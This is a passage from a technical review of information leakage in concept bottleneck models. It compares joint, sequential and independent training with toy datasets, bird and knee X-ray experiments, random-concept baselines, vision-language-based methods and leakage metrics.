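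They conclude from all this that independent training may be the only regime that provides the promised benefits of concept bottleneck models. Their knee results are much stronger evidence against joint training than against sequential training.

### A toy problem with a known ceiling

Real annotations always leave some doubt about how well the head could have predicted the label from the true concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues removed that doubt, also in 2021, with an artificial dataset. Each example starts from three numbers, x, y and z, drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is 1 when at least two of them are. The model receives only seven features computed from these numbers: w + sin w and w + cos w for each number w, plus the sum of the three squares.

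They then dropped the concept for z and trained a joint model with two outputs. The best possible score from the two remaining concepts follows from counting cases. If x and y are both positive, the label is certainly 1, and if neither is, it is certainly 0. In the other half of the examples it depends entirely on z, so a head that knows only the two true concepts has to guess. It can be right at most 75% of the time. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%, but the count gives 75%, which is also what their reference network scored.)

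The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. By the same count of cases, the highest possible AUC using the two true concepts is 0.875. The reference network reached exactly 0.875, and the joint model reached 0.999.

To find where the extra information was, they measured how well each output alone predicted each concept. The concepts are independent, so an output that contained only its own concept would score 0.5 on the others. The table shows the results for the outputs assigned to x and y, in that order, with λ = 0.1.

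| Joint model | Own concept | Each other's concept | Concept for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts labelled | above 0.999 for both | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| x and y labelled | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.74 |
| x and y labelled, one unlabelled unit added | above 0.999 for both | 0.60, 0.59 | 0.68, 0.69 |

Without a concept for z, the model's outputs for x and y predicted z better and their own concepts slightly worse. The true label would also score about 0.75 at predicting z, since the two agree in three quarters of examples. The outputs may therefore contain z itself or only the label. Either would be leakage and would mislead a user who read the first output as "x is positive".

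The first row is in some ways more surprising, because every output still contains some information about the other two concepts even though the three true concepts fully determine the label.

The third row tests an obvious remedy, which is to add a unit without a concept label to encode the missing information, z. In these experiments the unit didn't do so reliably. Its AUC for z was 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs. This average can mislead, because an AUC near 0 means the unit ranks examples in nearly the reverse order, which is as informative as an AUC near 1. Training doesn't favour either direction for an unlabelled unit, so in some runs it may have encoded z backwards.

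The labelled outputs provide better evidence. Adding the extra unit restored their accuracy on their own concepts but only reduced the leakage. They still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, down from 0.75 but above the chance level of 0.5. The model also gained an output whose meaning nobody can identify.

Leakage also made x look more important in the trained head than it is in the true rule, where the three concepts count equally. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in a sequential model for digit images, so the task gradient is not the only source of leakage.

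### Bird models without the majority vote

Full replacement is a poor test for leakage in the standard bird experiments, because majority voting gives every photo of a species the same concept labels. For a harder test, one researcher trained models on 109 attributes as individual annotators had marked them for each photo. Joint models then identified the species in about 70% of the test photos and sequential models in about 40%, a much wider gap than with voted labels.

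Replacing all the predicted concepts reversed the ranking of the three training methods. The replacement values were annotations averaged over each species, which are less noisy than the annotation of any single photo. With these values, accuracy fell from about 70% to 15% for the joint models and from about 40% to 30% for the sequential models, but rose from near zero to 40 to 50% for the independent models.

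Part of the drop may come from the change of format, because the head was trained on an encoder's outputs, not on averages. But the sequential models lost only about 10 points from the same change, compared with 55 for the joint models. Most of the joint models' accuracy evidently came from extra information in their outputs, and replacing those outputs with averages removed it.

In the same experiments, two joint models trained separately, with newly initialized concept layers, encoded their extra information in nearly the same way, which the argument about gradients doesn't predict. The head of one model could use the concept outputs of the other with hardly any loss of accuracy. Both models had started from the same network, pretrained on a large set of everyday photographs. When the whole network started from random weights, the models no longer shared an encoding. Pretraining seems to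 supply features that are useful for telling species apart, and joint training then routes them through the concept outputs in similar ways each time. Heads transferred less well between models trained with different values of λ.

The extra information tended to sit in attributes that are nearly always absent or nearly always present. An accurate output for such an attribute provides little information about most photos, which leaves the most room for other content. A sequential head performed better on a joint encoder's outputs, which it had never been trained on, than on its own encoder's outputs. Some of the leaked information must therefore take a form that an ordinary concept head can already use, such as switching on attributes typical of the right species, so swapping in a head that has never trained with the encoder would not be enough to remove it.

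### A case with little leakage

The agents in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* are the main counterexample. As the previous section described, joint agents and agents with a stop-gradient earned about the same reward in a simple version of the cooking game. In a different game, where agents clear pollution and collect apples, replacing the estimated concepts with true ones reduced reward very little. The paper doesn't report both tests for either game.

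These concepts should discourage leakage more than those for knees and birds, because they cover most of what an agent needs to choose its next move and the simulator supplies their values exactly, without coarse grades or disagreement between annotators. They include the agents' positions and orientations, the locations of the nearest apple and the nearest pollution, and, in the cooking game, what each agent is carrying.

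The dissertation argues that the concepts are sufficient because agents with a bottleneck earned as much reward as agents without one, provided λ was no higher than 0.5. This argument is weak on its own, because leakage can produce the same match. The one-concept knee models also came close to an ordinary network, even though one knee finding is plainly not sufficient. The replacement test is better evidence, because agents that depended on leaked information should have done much worse once true concept values overwrote it.

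### Later tests with shorter lists

The contrast between the game and knee results suggests that missing concepts cause much of the leakage. Parisini and colleagues tested this directly in 2025 by training joint soft models on five datasets, each with a full and a shortened concept list, at low, intermediate and high λ. The datasets were a variant of the three-number problem, two sets of computer-generated shapes, the birds (shortened from 112 concepts to 22), and photographs of skin lesions (shortened from 18 to 10).

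Shortening the concept lists cut the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts from about 100% to between 66% and 84%, but joint models at low λ kept roughly the accuracy they had with full lists. Parisini and colleagues then scored the outputs with CTL and ICL, which the earlier studies did not have, and found more leakage with the shortened list in 14 of the 15 comparisons. This confirms the earlier finding without relying on a joint model being more accurate than a head trained on true concepts.

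In a 2026 paper defending some forms of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern in bird classifiers. As the concept list got shorter, independent models lost more accuracy than models from training regimes that let label information leak into the concepts. When a user corrected their concepts, joint models trained on 22 concepts barely improved, while those trained on all 112 did improve, though less than independent models.

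## Why sequential training still leaks

A sequentially trained encoder receives no task gradient, so it isn't trained to encode label information in its concept outputs. Yet the sequential knee models predicted severity better than the concept oracle on nine of the ten findings. Coarse and missing annotations can explain some of this advantage, but it also appears on artificial data with exact concept labels. The head must therefore be getting label information from the encoder.

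### A concept output reveals where an input lies

A concept probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. Two inputs on the same side of the boundary therefore have the same predicted concept but usually different probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute leakage in sequential models to this difference.

Lockhart and colleagues illustrate it with four clusters of points on a plane. The last column below shows what an encoder would output at each cluster's centre if its logit equalled the point's second coordinate.

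| Cluster centre | True concept | Label | Concept output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The true concept doesn't help predict the label, because each concept value occurs equally often with both labels. A horizontal line at height 0 separates the two concept values, so the encoder needs only height to predict the concept. But height also separates the two clusters on each side of the line. Even if the encoder was trained without labels, a head trained on its outputs can learn that values near 0.12 and 0.73 go with label 0 and that values near 0.27 and 0.88 go with label 1.

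Training the encoder for longer doesn't solve the problem. If its logits become five times as large, the outputs are 0.00005, 0.007, 0.993 and 0.99995. The concept loss is then almost zero, but the four outputs still differ, and a head that takes logits as input can separate them even more easily. Rounding reduces the four outputs to two values, 0 and 1, which is why accuracy fell to about chance when Lockhart and colleagues did this in the experiment. In another of their datasets, every point had a concept value of 0, but a head using the soft outputs still predicted the label with 98.1% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for rounded outputs.

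Some label information would remain even with an ideal encoder. Lockhart and colleagues also built a dataset in which the points with label 0 carry no information about their concept. The correct output for those points is 0.5, so the head can predict label 0 from an output of 0.5. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft outputs and 51.9% with rounded ones. They consider this a legitimate use of uncertainty, unlike the first example, where the concept is obvious for most points and the outputs differ anyway. Both count as leakage under the conditional formula I(y; ĉ | c).

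### Predicting parity from digits that never appear

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the mechanism on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts was therefore 0 for every image, so a head given the true values could only guess.

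The encoder and head each had two hidden layers of 128 units. After sequential training, the model predicted parity with 69% accuracy. Reaching this accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no label requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the label. The true concepts contain no information about parity, so all of this information is leakage.

To find the source, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component of the images, which is the direction in pixel space along which they vary most. An image's position along this direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The "is 4" and "is 5" outputs had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with that position. Training had pushed both outputs toward 0 for every image, but the small differences that remained roughly followed the main variation in the data. A user could easily misread such a result. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues,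 a model's predicted probability of increased tremors is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, although actual tremors in the data may have little to do with the diagnosis.

Concepts that never occur in the data are an extreme case, and a repeat of the experiment suggests that they exaggerate the effect. Lockhart and colleagues used the concepts "is 3" and "is 4" and a head that takes a majority vote among the three most similar training examples. Without any 3s or 4s in the data, accuracy was 67.3% with soft outputs and 50.5% with rounded ones. With those digits included, it was 64.2% and 59.6%, so the advantage of soft outputs fell from about 17 percentage points to about 5. The true concepts would allow about 60% accuracy, because they determine the parity of one digit in five and give no information about the parity of the rest.

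### When the concept layer barely changes the data

A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues uses concepts that do help with the task. Each point has two features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts, with 300 points per concept. About 60% of points have a positive label, and the boundary between the labels cuts across the concepts. The table shows how accurately a network predicts the label from different inputs.

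| Input | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concepts | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
| Predicted concepts, linear outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The encoder with linear outputs identified the correct concept for only 87.0% of test points, but the head performed much better with the encoder's predictions than with the true concepts.

Exactly one concept is true of each point, so the encoder's three outputs always add up to roughly 1 and only two can vary freely, the same number of dimensions as the original data. Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the outputs and found the original arrangement of points only slightly distorted, with the label boundary mostly intact. The head was therefore solving nearly the same problem as a network that sees the features directly. Sigmoid outputs distort the arrangement more because they squeeze values toward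 0 and 1, which makes the label boundary harder to learn.

Both versions use the same concepts, labels and data, but changing the output function changes task accuracy by 6.4 points. A designer who judged the concepts' relevance by that accuracy would get a different answer for each version.

### Random concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the meaningful concepts with random ones. They took 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to predict whether the digit was even. For each concept, they drew a random weight for every pixel and a random threshold, then marked the concept as present if the weighted sum of the pixels was below the threshold. Each concept is therefore one side of a random hyperplane in the space of images. They trained one head on the encoder's soft outputs and another on the 0/1 values of the same concepts. The figures are averages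 over ten runs.

| Number of random concepts | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network given all 784 pixels reached 99% accuracy. With 100 random concepts, the soft model came within 7 percentage points of that. Each soft output gives the head another approximate measurement of the image, and with enough of these measurements the head can recover much of the image.

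The hard column shows that even exact values of meaningless concepts can predict a label well, so high accuracy from hard concepts doesn't establish that the concepts mean anything. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 regions of the image space, and digits of the same kind tend to fall in the same regions. This isn't leakage in the formal sense, because the head receives no information beyond the exact concept values.

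These concepts were also less random than they sound. Mahinpei and colleagues drew the pixel weights from between 0 and 1. Because no weight was negative, each concept mostly indicates whether an image contains less than a certain amount of ink. This helps to predict parity because zeros and sixes generally contain more ink than ones and sevens. Later concepts mostly add more thresholds for nearly the same quantity, which may be why hard accuracy levels off near 78%.

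Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take, whereas Parisini and colleagues write that hard, independently trained models can't leak by definition. Under the conditional formula, that is true when the rounded predictions are correct, but errors can still contain label information. Suppose that, among knees without a bone spur, an encoder wrongly reports one in 30% of severe cases but only 10% of mild cases. A reported spur in these knees is then evidence of severity, even though the output is always 0 or 1.

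### One encoder, two heads

Because sequential and independent training share an encoder, I(y; ĉ | c) is the same for both, and so are CTL and ICL. (Two encoders trained from different random starts will differ slightly, but the choice of regime doesn't cause that difference.)

Such a score doesn't measure whether a model uses the leaked information. In the four-cluster example, if the clusters are tight enough for the outputs to separate them completely, the leakage is 1 bit under either regime, the maximum for a binary label. The independent head trains on the true concept, which occurs equally often with both labels, so it learns to give each label a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time. The sequential head can learn the four output values and use the leaked information to get every label right.

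An independently trained head can still be affected by leakage. As Ragkousis and Parbhoo describe the procedure, it learns from 0/1 concept values but receives probabilities at test time. If it gives a concept a large weight, an output of 0.27 will affect its prediction differently from an output of 0.12. But the head wasn't trained to use that difference, so any benefit is accidental.

This distinction helps resolve an apparent disagreement from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues wrote that independent and sequential models "have no incentive to learn the targets before the concept layer" and concluded that both should perform about as well as the concept oracle. A few months later, Mahinpei and colleagues showed a sequential model doing far better than its true concepts allowed. The claim about incentives is correct for the encoder, since no part of its loss rewards label information. But the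 encoder's outputs can still contain that information as a by-product of measuring how far inputs lie from a boundary, and training pushes the head to use it because doing so lowers the task loss.

More recent papers still differ on how well sequential training prevents leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* states that it mitigates leakage because the encoder trains separately, which is reasonable as a comparison with joint training. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls strictly sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol". Its bird model has several heads, which use shorter or longer portions of one ranked concept list. Under sequential training, the model reached 72.09% accuracy with 16 concepts and 73.75% with 112, and the paper attributes the small difference to the ranking. That may be right, since 16 yes-or-no values allow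 65,536 combinations and there are only 200 species. But leakage through the 16 outputs could produce the same result, even without a task gradient. A head trained on the true values of those 16 concepts would show how much of the accuracy they can account for.

### Models built on vision-language models

Sequential training matters more now because many recent concept models have no human concept labels and rely instead on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The best known, CLIP, turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space. The score for a concept such as "striped wings" is the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector, so it measures the image's position along the phrase's direction.

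The leading methods differ in how they obtain the scores, but all of them fit the head to predicted values:

- **LaBo and Post-hoc CBM** can apply the head directly to CLIP's similarity scores.
- **Label-free CBM** trains a layer to reproduce such scores and then fits a linear head to its outputs.
- **VLG-CBM**, from Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, trains a concept layer on labels from an object detector, freezes it and fits a linear head to its logits.
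- **M-CBM**, from De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, does the same with labels from the language model GPT-4.1, for concepts that it extracts from an existing classifier.

The last two papers call their method sequential. The CLIP-based methods can't use independent training without extra annotation, because they produce scores but no 0/1 concept values to train a head on. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) makes the related point that leakage is much harder to mitigate without true concept values.

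In some of these models, the encoder has been trained on the task labels before it learns the concepts. The image network usually used in the bird experiments was trained on the bird species, and M-CBM starts from a classifier that has learned its task. Freezing such a network stops new label information from entering, but its features already separate the classes.

### Random words that classify images

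Srivastava and colleagues proved how much a linear concept layer can pass on without any concept training at all. Suppose an image network produces d features and the concept layer has k outputs, each a random weighted sum of those features. Let w be the weights of any linear classifier that reads the features directly. A linear head on the random outputs can imitate that classifier with an expected squared error of at most

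$$v_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad (k < d), \qquad 0 \quad (k \geq d)$$

where v_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The reason is ordinary algebra. Each output is one equation in d unknown features, so d independent equations determine all of them. Once there are at least as many concepts as features, the bottleneck doesn't restrict a linear classifier at all.

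Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many concepts the head uses for each class. The table gives accuracy when the head uses an average of five concepts per class.

| Concept layer | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random and untrained | 68.91% | 41.49% |
| Label-free CBM | 53.51% | 60.30% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 73.15% |

The limit helps on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where both trained layers do much better than the random one. On bird images, the random layer still beats Label-free CBM by 15 points, probably because the underlying network had already learned to separate the species.

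VLG-CBM's lead was weak evidence that its concepts were meaningful. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the model still came close to the 76.67% accuracy of an ordinary bird classifier while relying on only one or two concepts per prediction. They trace this to the annotation process, in which VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain species in advance and looks for it only in images of those species. A concept that can be marked present only in photos of one species is almost a label for that species, so the encoder learns the task from its concept labels.

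When De Santis and colleagues searched every image for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random words. Their own M-CBM did better with real concepts than with random words when three to five concepts accounted for most of each prediction. When ten or more did, it performed about equally well with both.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used even less relevant concepts. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear models scored over 85% when the concepts were either meaningless strings such as "yeoxs" or vocabulary from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. They point out that a linear concept layer followed by a linear head is equivalent to a single linear classifier, so the concept names may make no difference to the predictions.

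As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the concept encoder. With that change, switching from relevant to random concepts reduced accuracy by about 25 points. A non-linear model with relevant concepts scored about 82%, so accuracy with random concepts apparently stayed above 50%, in a task where guessing gives 1%. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that the non-linear step forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The non-linear encoders in the digit experiments also leaked.

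### Measuring leakage with a fixed vocabulary

Tests with random words as concepts show that accuracy can come from something other than the concepts, but they don't measure how much models with sensible concepts leak. To study that leakage, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives every model the same human-chosen concepts and compares each model's outputs with human annotations. It uses the F1 comparison between linear classifiers described earlier, starting with the concept least correlated with the label and adding the others one at a time.

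For the first ℓ concepts, let gap_ℓ be the F1 score from predicted values minus the F1 score from true values. The overall score is

$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell,\, 0)}{1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\mathrm{true}}(\ell)}$$

The denominator is the average gap between the true concepts' F1 score and a perfect score of 1. If the true concepts average 0.6 and the predicted concepts score 0.2 higher at every step, LEAK is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, meaning the predicted concepts close half of the gap.

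The study used three datasets. Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes and 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. CelebA has photos of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes. The third is the bird dataset, with its 112 concepts. The "naïve" model below learned its concepts from a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers about each training image. Each cell gives LEAK, then the model's F1 score for the label in brackets, averaged over five runs.

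| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concept labels | 0.18 (0.99) | 0.41 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.69) |
| Naïve | 0.14 (0.54) | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.66) |
| LaBo | 0.81 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.27) |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.99) | 0.01 (0.68) |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 (0.52) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.60) |

The model with human labels leaked on all three datasets, even on Shapes3d, where its concept predictions were almost perfect. Vision-language supervision often made leakage much worse, but no method was consistently the best or worst. VLG-CBM had the lowest leakage score on Shapes3d and the second highest on CelebA. Its low score on Shapes3d isn't impressive, because its outputs were barely useful for the task.

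The CelebA result is the strongest evidence of leakage. Even when the classifiers used all 39 concepts, every model's predicted concepts gave a higher F1 score than the true concepts, so a short concept list can't explain the difference.

The near-zero scores for birds are weak evidence of low leakage. Because of the majority vote, the true bird concepts identify species very well once the list of concepts is reasonably long. Predicted concepts then usually do worse, so the gap is negative and the formula counts it as zero. Label-free CBM could therefore leak a good deal and still score 0.01. The linear classifiers can also miss leakage that a more flexible head could use. In the four-cluster example, where the labels alternate as the output rises, a linear classifier could get at most 75% right.

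Leaked information about gender may also affect models that aren't supposed to predict gender. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) measured how much CLIP-based classifiers exaggerate the gender patterns in their data. A concept bottleneck model scored 8.19% and an ordinary network on the same CLIP features scored 8.68%, so the bottleneck removed very little of the bias. Most of the concepts weren't about gender, and the paper suggests leakage as a possible reason the bias remained. Alternatively, ordinary concepts, such as objects in the scene, may correlate with gender in the photos. Comparing the result with a head trained on true concept values could separate the two explanations, but it would require the human annotations these models are designed to avoid.

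## What independent training prevents and what it costs in accuracy

An independently trained head learns only from true concept values. In the fur-and-tail example, its input is (1, 1) for every cat and every dog. The two values never differ during training, so the head can't learn to tell cats from dogs by subtracting one from the other.

Espinosa Zarlenga treats independent training as a limiting case of joint training. A developer can add a penalty to the joint loss for label errors the head still makes when it receives the true value of every concept. As the weight on this penalty grows, performance on true concepts counts for more, and in the limit the head learns only from true concepts.

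### What still gets through

Independent training doesn't remove the extra information in the soft outputs, and the head still responds to values between 0 and 1. This improves accuracy when larger outputs correspond to more severe disease, which is probably why the independent knee models beat the concept oracle on some findings.

Rounding concept predictions to 0 or 1 removes the intermediate values. Havasi and colleagues write that hard models, which use the rounded predictions, avoid leakage. Parisini and colleagues define leakage in a way that rules it out in hard models. So do Ragkousis and Parbhoo, who count as leakage only the information that soft concepts add to hard ones.

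Under the conditional formula I(y; ĉ | c), hard predictions can still leak through their errors. In the earlier example of knees without a bone spur, the encoder wrongly reports a spur in 30% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. If 40% of these knees are severe, the false reports provide about 0.05 bits of information about severity. Suppose a head trained only on true values has learned to call a knee severe if it has a spur and mild if it doesn't. Given the true values, it would call all these knees mild and classify 60% correctly. The encoder's errors raise its accuracy to 66% (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9).

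Existing measurements don't establish how large this effect is. Parisini and colleagues found that the CTL and ICL scores of hard models did not differ significantly from zero, but they used synthetic data on which similar models predicted over 99% of concept values correctly, so there were few errors to carry information. Their intervention score, S_int, can't measure the effect either, because a hard model's head is the reference head and the score is zero by construction. Makonnen and colleagues state that hard concepts also leak, though more weakly, and cite Mahinpei and colleagues. But in the random-concept experiment behind that claim, the hard head received exact concept values, so its accuracy came from the concepts themselves.

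The effect is much larger in the bird data and has a different cause. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues trained encoders on the species-level labels that the majority vote produces, without any task loss. A linear classifier fitted to the rounded outputs of one encoder identified the species in 72.6% of test photos. The best classifier given the attributes that an annotator had marked in each photo identified the species in 37.5%. These annotations are noisy, so cleaner ones might allow higher accuracy. Even so, the rounded outputs seem to contain a good deal of information about the species beyond the attributes that people could see.

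That linear classifier learned from predicted values, as a sequential head does. Saralajew and colleagues also tried a rule that picks the species whose voted profile is closest to the rounded outputs. Like an independent head, the rule relies only on true concept values. With an encoder that could use only small patches of the image, it identified 45% of photos correctly, about as many as classifiers fitted to that encoder's outputs. An independent head could evidently use most of this information too, because training on the concept labels led the encoder to predict species profiles.

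Whether this is leakage depends on how the true concepts are defined. If they are the voted species profile, they already identify the species, so the formula gives roughly zero leakage. If they are what a person can see in the photo, hard and independently trained bird models can leak heavily.

### Why the head makes mistakes on predicted concepts

The main drawback of independent training is that the head is trained on the true concepts c but receives the predictions ĉ at test time, which have a different distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* describes this mismatch as a weakness of independent models and says they tend to perform worse.

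Suppose a knee is severe exactly when it has both bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A head trained on true values could compute

$$\hat y = \sigma(20\,c_1 + 20\,c_2 - 30)$$

which is almost 1 when both findings are present and almost 0 otherwise. For a blurry x-ray, the encoder gives each finding a probability of 0.7. Suppose also that in x-rays like this one, the two findings nearly always occur together. The knee then has about a 70% chance of being severe. But the head computes σ(14 + 14 − 30) = σ(−2), which is 12%, and classifies the knee as mild. A sequential head would have trained on outputs near (0.7, 0.7) together with their labels, so it could have learned the right answer.

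The problem comes from the head's non-linearity. If the label is a number and the head is linear, its output for the average concept value equals the average of its outputs over the possible values, so receiving a well-calibrated average does no harm. Koh and colleagues analysed such a case, in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of the input and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. They compared the excess error of an independent model, meaning the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable, with that of an ordinary regression from input to label. As the amount of training data grows,

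$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent}}{\text{excess error, ordinary}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input features, and r is the noise variance of the concepts divided by that of the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and a label ten times as noisy as the concepts, the independent model's excess error is at most a tenth of the ordinary model's. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about a half. A bottleneck can therefore improve accuracy, but only because this setting assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that bears on the label.

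### Accuracy under the three regimes

The table gives the test errors that Koh and colleagues reported, with two standard deviations over random starts. The last column gives errors on a version of the bird data with altered backgrounds.

| Model | Knees (RMSE) | Birds (error) | Birds, shuffled backgrounds (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 | 0.482 ± 0.008 |
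| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 | 0.496 ± 0.009 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 | 0.482 ± 0.018 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 | 0.627 ± 0.013 |

On the knee task, the independent model's error is 0.017 higher than that of the joint and sequential models, a difference smaller than the independent model's own variation between runs. Its error is also no higher than the ordinary network's.

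The independent model's error rate on bird photos is about 4 percentage points higher than the joint model's. The mismatch can't explain this difference, because sequential training removes the mismatch and is no more accurate. The joint model's advantage must come from letting the task loss change the encoder, which only joint training does. About 60% of that advantage disappeared when Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead of logits to the joint model's head.

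The majority vote probably keeps the mismatch small here. The encoder reproduces 96.6% of the voted values, so its outputs usually look much like the vectors the head trained on. In the experiment that used individual annotators' labels without a vote, sequential models identified about 40% of test photos and independent models almost none. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a single annotator labelled each photo, and the labels are noisy. When labels vary between similar photos, an encoder's best prediction is an intermediate value, and an independent head has never trained on vectors of such values.

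### Replacing predictions with true values

On knee X-rays, the independent model had slightly higher error than the joint and sequential models when all three used their own predicted findings, but the lowest error when Koh and colleagues replaced all ten findings with the radiologists' values. They replaced the findings in a fixed order, and the first two replacements reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

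This reversal follows almost directly from the training objectives. When true values replace all the predicted concepts, an independent model becomes a concept oracle, since its head receives the kind of input it trained on. A sequential or joint head trained on predictions, so its input no longer matches its training. Sequential training thus moves the mismatch from ordinary use to use with corrected concepts. A developer who expects users to correct many concepts has more reason to accept the independent model's slightly higher starting error.

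Independent training doesn't guarantee that corrections work well. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer knee head with a linear one, the independent model's accuracy without corrections stayed the same, but corrections improved it less. They don't explain why. Encoder errors may initially hide the linear head's inability to represent how the findings determine severity, and corrections would expose it by removing those errors.

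On birds, corrections also helped the independent model most, while the joint model with logits did not improve, though the earlier caveat about choosing replacement logits applies here too. Koh and colleagues took the replacement values from the voted species profile, but only for parts visible in the photo. The independent head had trained on those same profiles, so the test probably overstates how much the independent model would gain from a user who describes an individual bird.

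### Shuffled backgrounds

For the last column of the table, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photo and pasted it onto a new background. During training, each species appeared against its own kind of background. At test time they shuffled the pairing, so a species that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop. All the bottleneck models did better than the ordinary network, which had learned to use the background. Several species share each concept, so in training each concept appeared against several kinds of background and was less closely tied to any one of them than a species was.

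The joint model's advantage over the independent model disappeared, with both at 0.482. Some of the information that joint training adds to the concept outputs may come from the background, which would cause errors in the head when backgrounds change. But the experiment doesn't measure leakage, and concept errors also roughly doubled for all three bottleneck models, to about 7%. The result shows that an accuracy advantage on familiar data can disappear when the data change, at least when the change is this extreme.

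### Hard concepts and the autoregressive encoder

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models on the bird dataset and on hospital records from the MIMIC-III dataset. For the hospital records, the models predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as a patient's vital signs depart from normal. The 22 concepts are findings such as "mild fever", worth one point, and "severe hypotension", worth three. In both datasets, the concepts contain all the information about the label that the input does, so missing concepts can't explain differences in accuracy.

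Their hard model draws 200 sets of 0/1 values from the encoder's probabilities instead of rounding them, runs the head on each set and averages the predictions. The head always receives the kind of input it trained on. For the blurry x-ray above, separate draws at 0.7 would produce both findings 49% of the time, so the model would put the chance of severe disease at 49% instead of 12%. The average still changes with the exact probabilities, so sampling doesn't discard the information in them. The model is protected because its head trained on true concepts and never learned a code.

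| Model | Hospital, label accuracy | Birds, label accuracy | Hospital, all concepts right | Birds, all concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 45.9% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 48.1% |
| Soft, sequential | 47.6% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 46.1% |
| Hard | 46.6% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 68.0% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 48.5% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 81.4% |

The best joint models reached 48.0% on the hospital data and 82.7% on birds.

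The bird figures compare models that differ in more than whether their concepts are soft or hard. The soft models have a linear head, while the hard ones have a two-layer head with 200 hidden units. The hard model also trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 60 for the soft ones. Its encoder got every concept right in 68.0% of photos, compared with 48.1% for the soft independent model, although both encoders have the same training objective. Much of the hard model's lead of nearly 7 points may therefore come from longer training and a larger head.

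The hospital comparison is better controlled, because the models have heads of the same size, train for equally long and predict concepts equally well. Switching from probabilities to sampled values raises accuracy by 0.7 points, and sequential training raises it by 1.7. The mismatch therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on this task.

As Havasi and colleagues corrected more concepts, the soft independent and hard models became more accurate. The sequential and joint models quickly became less accurate, and they still made label errors when every concept was correct. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to corrections removing leaked information. Some of the decline may instead occur because corrections set probabilities to exactly 0 or 1, while their label heads were trained on less extreme values.

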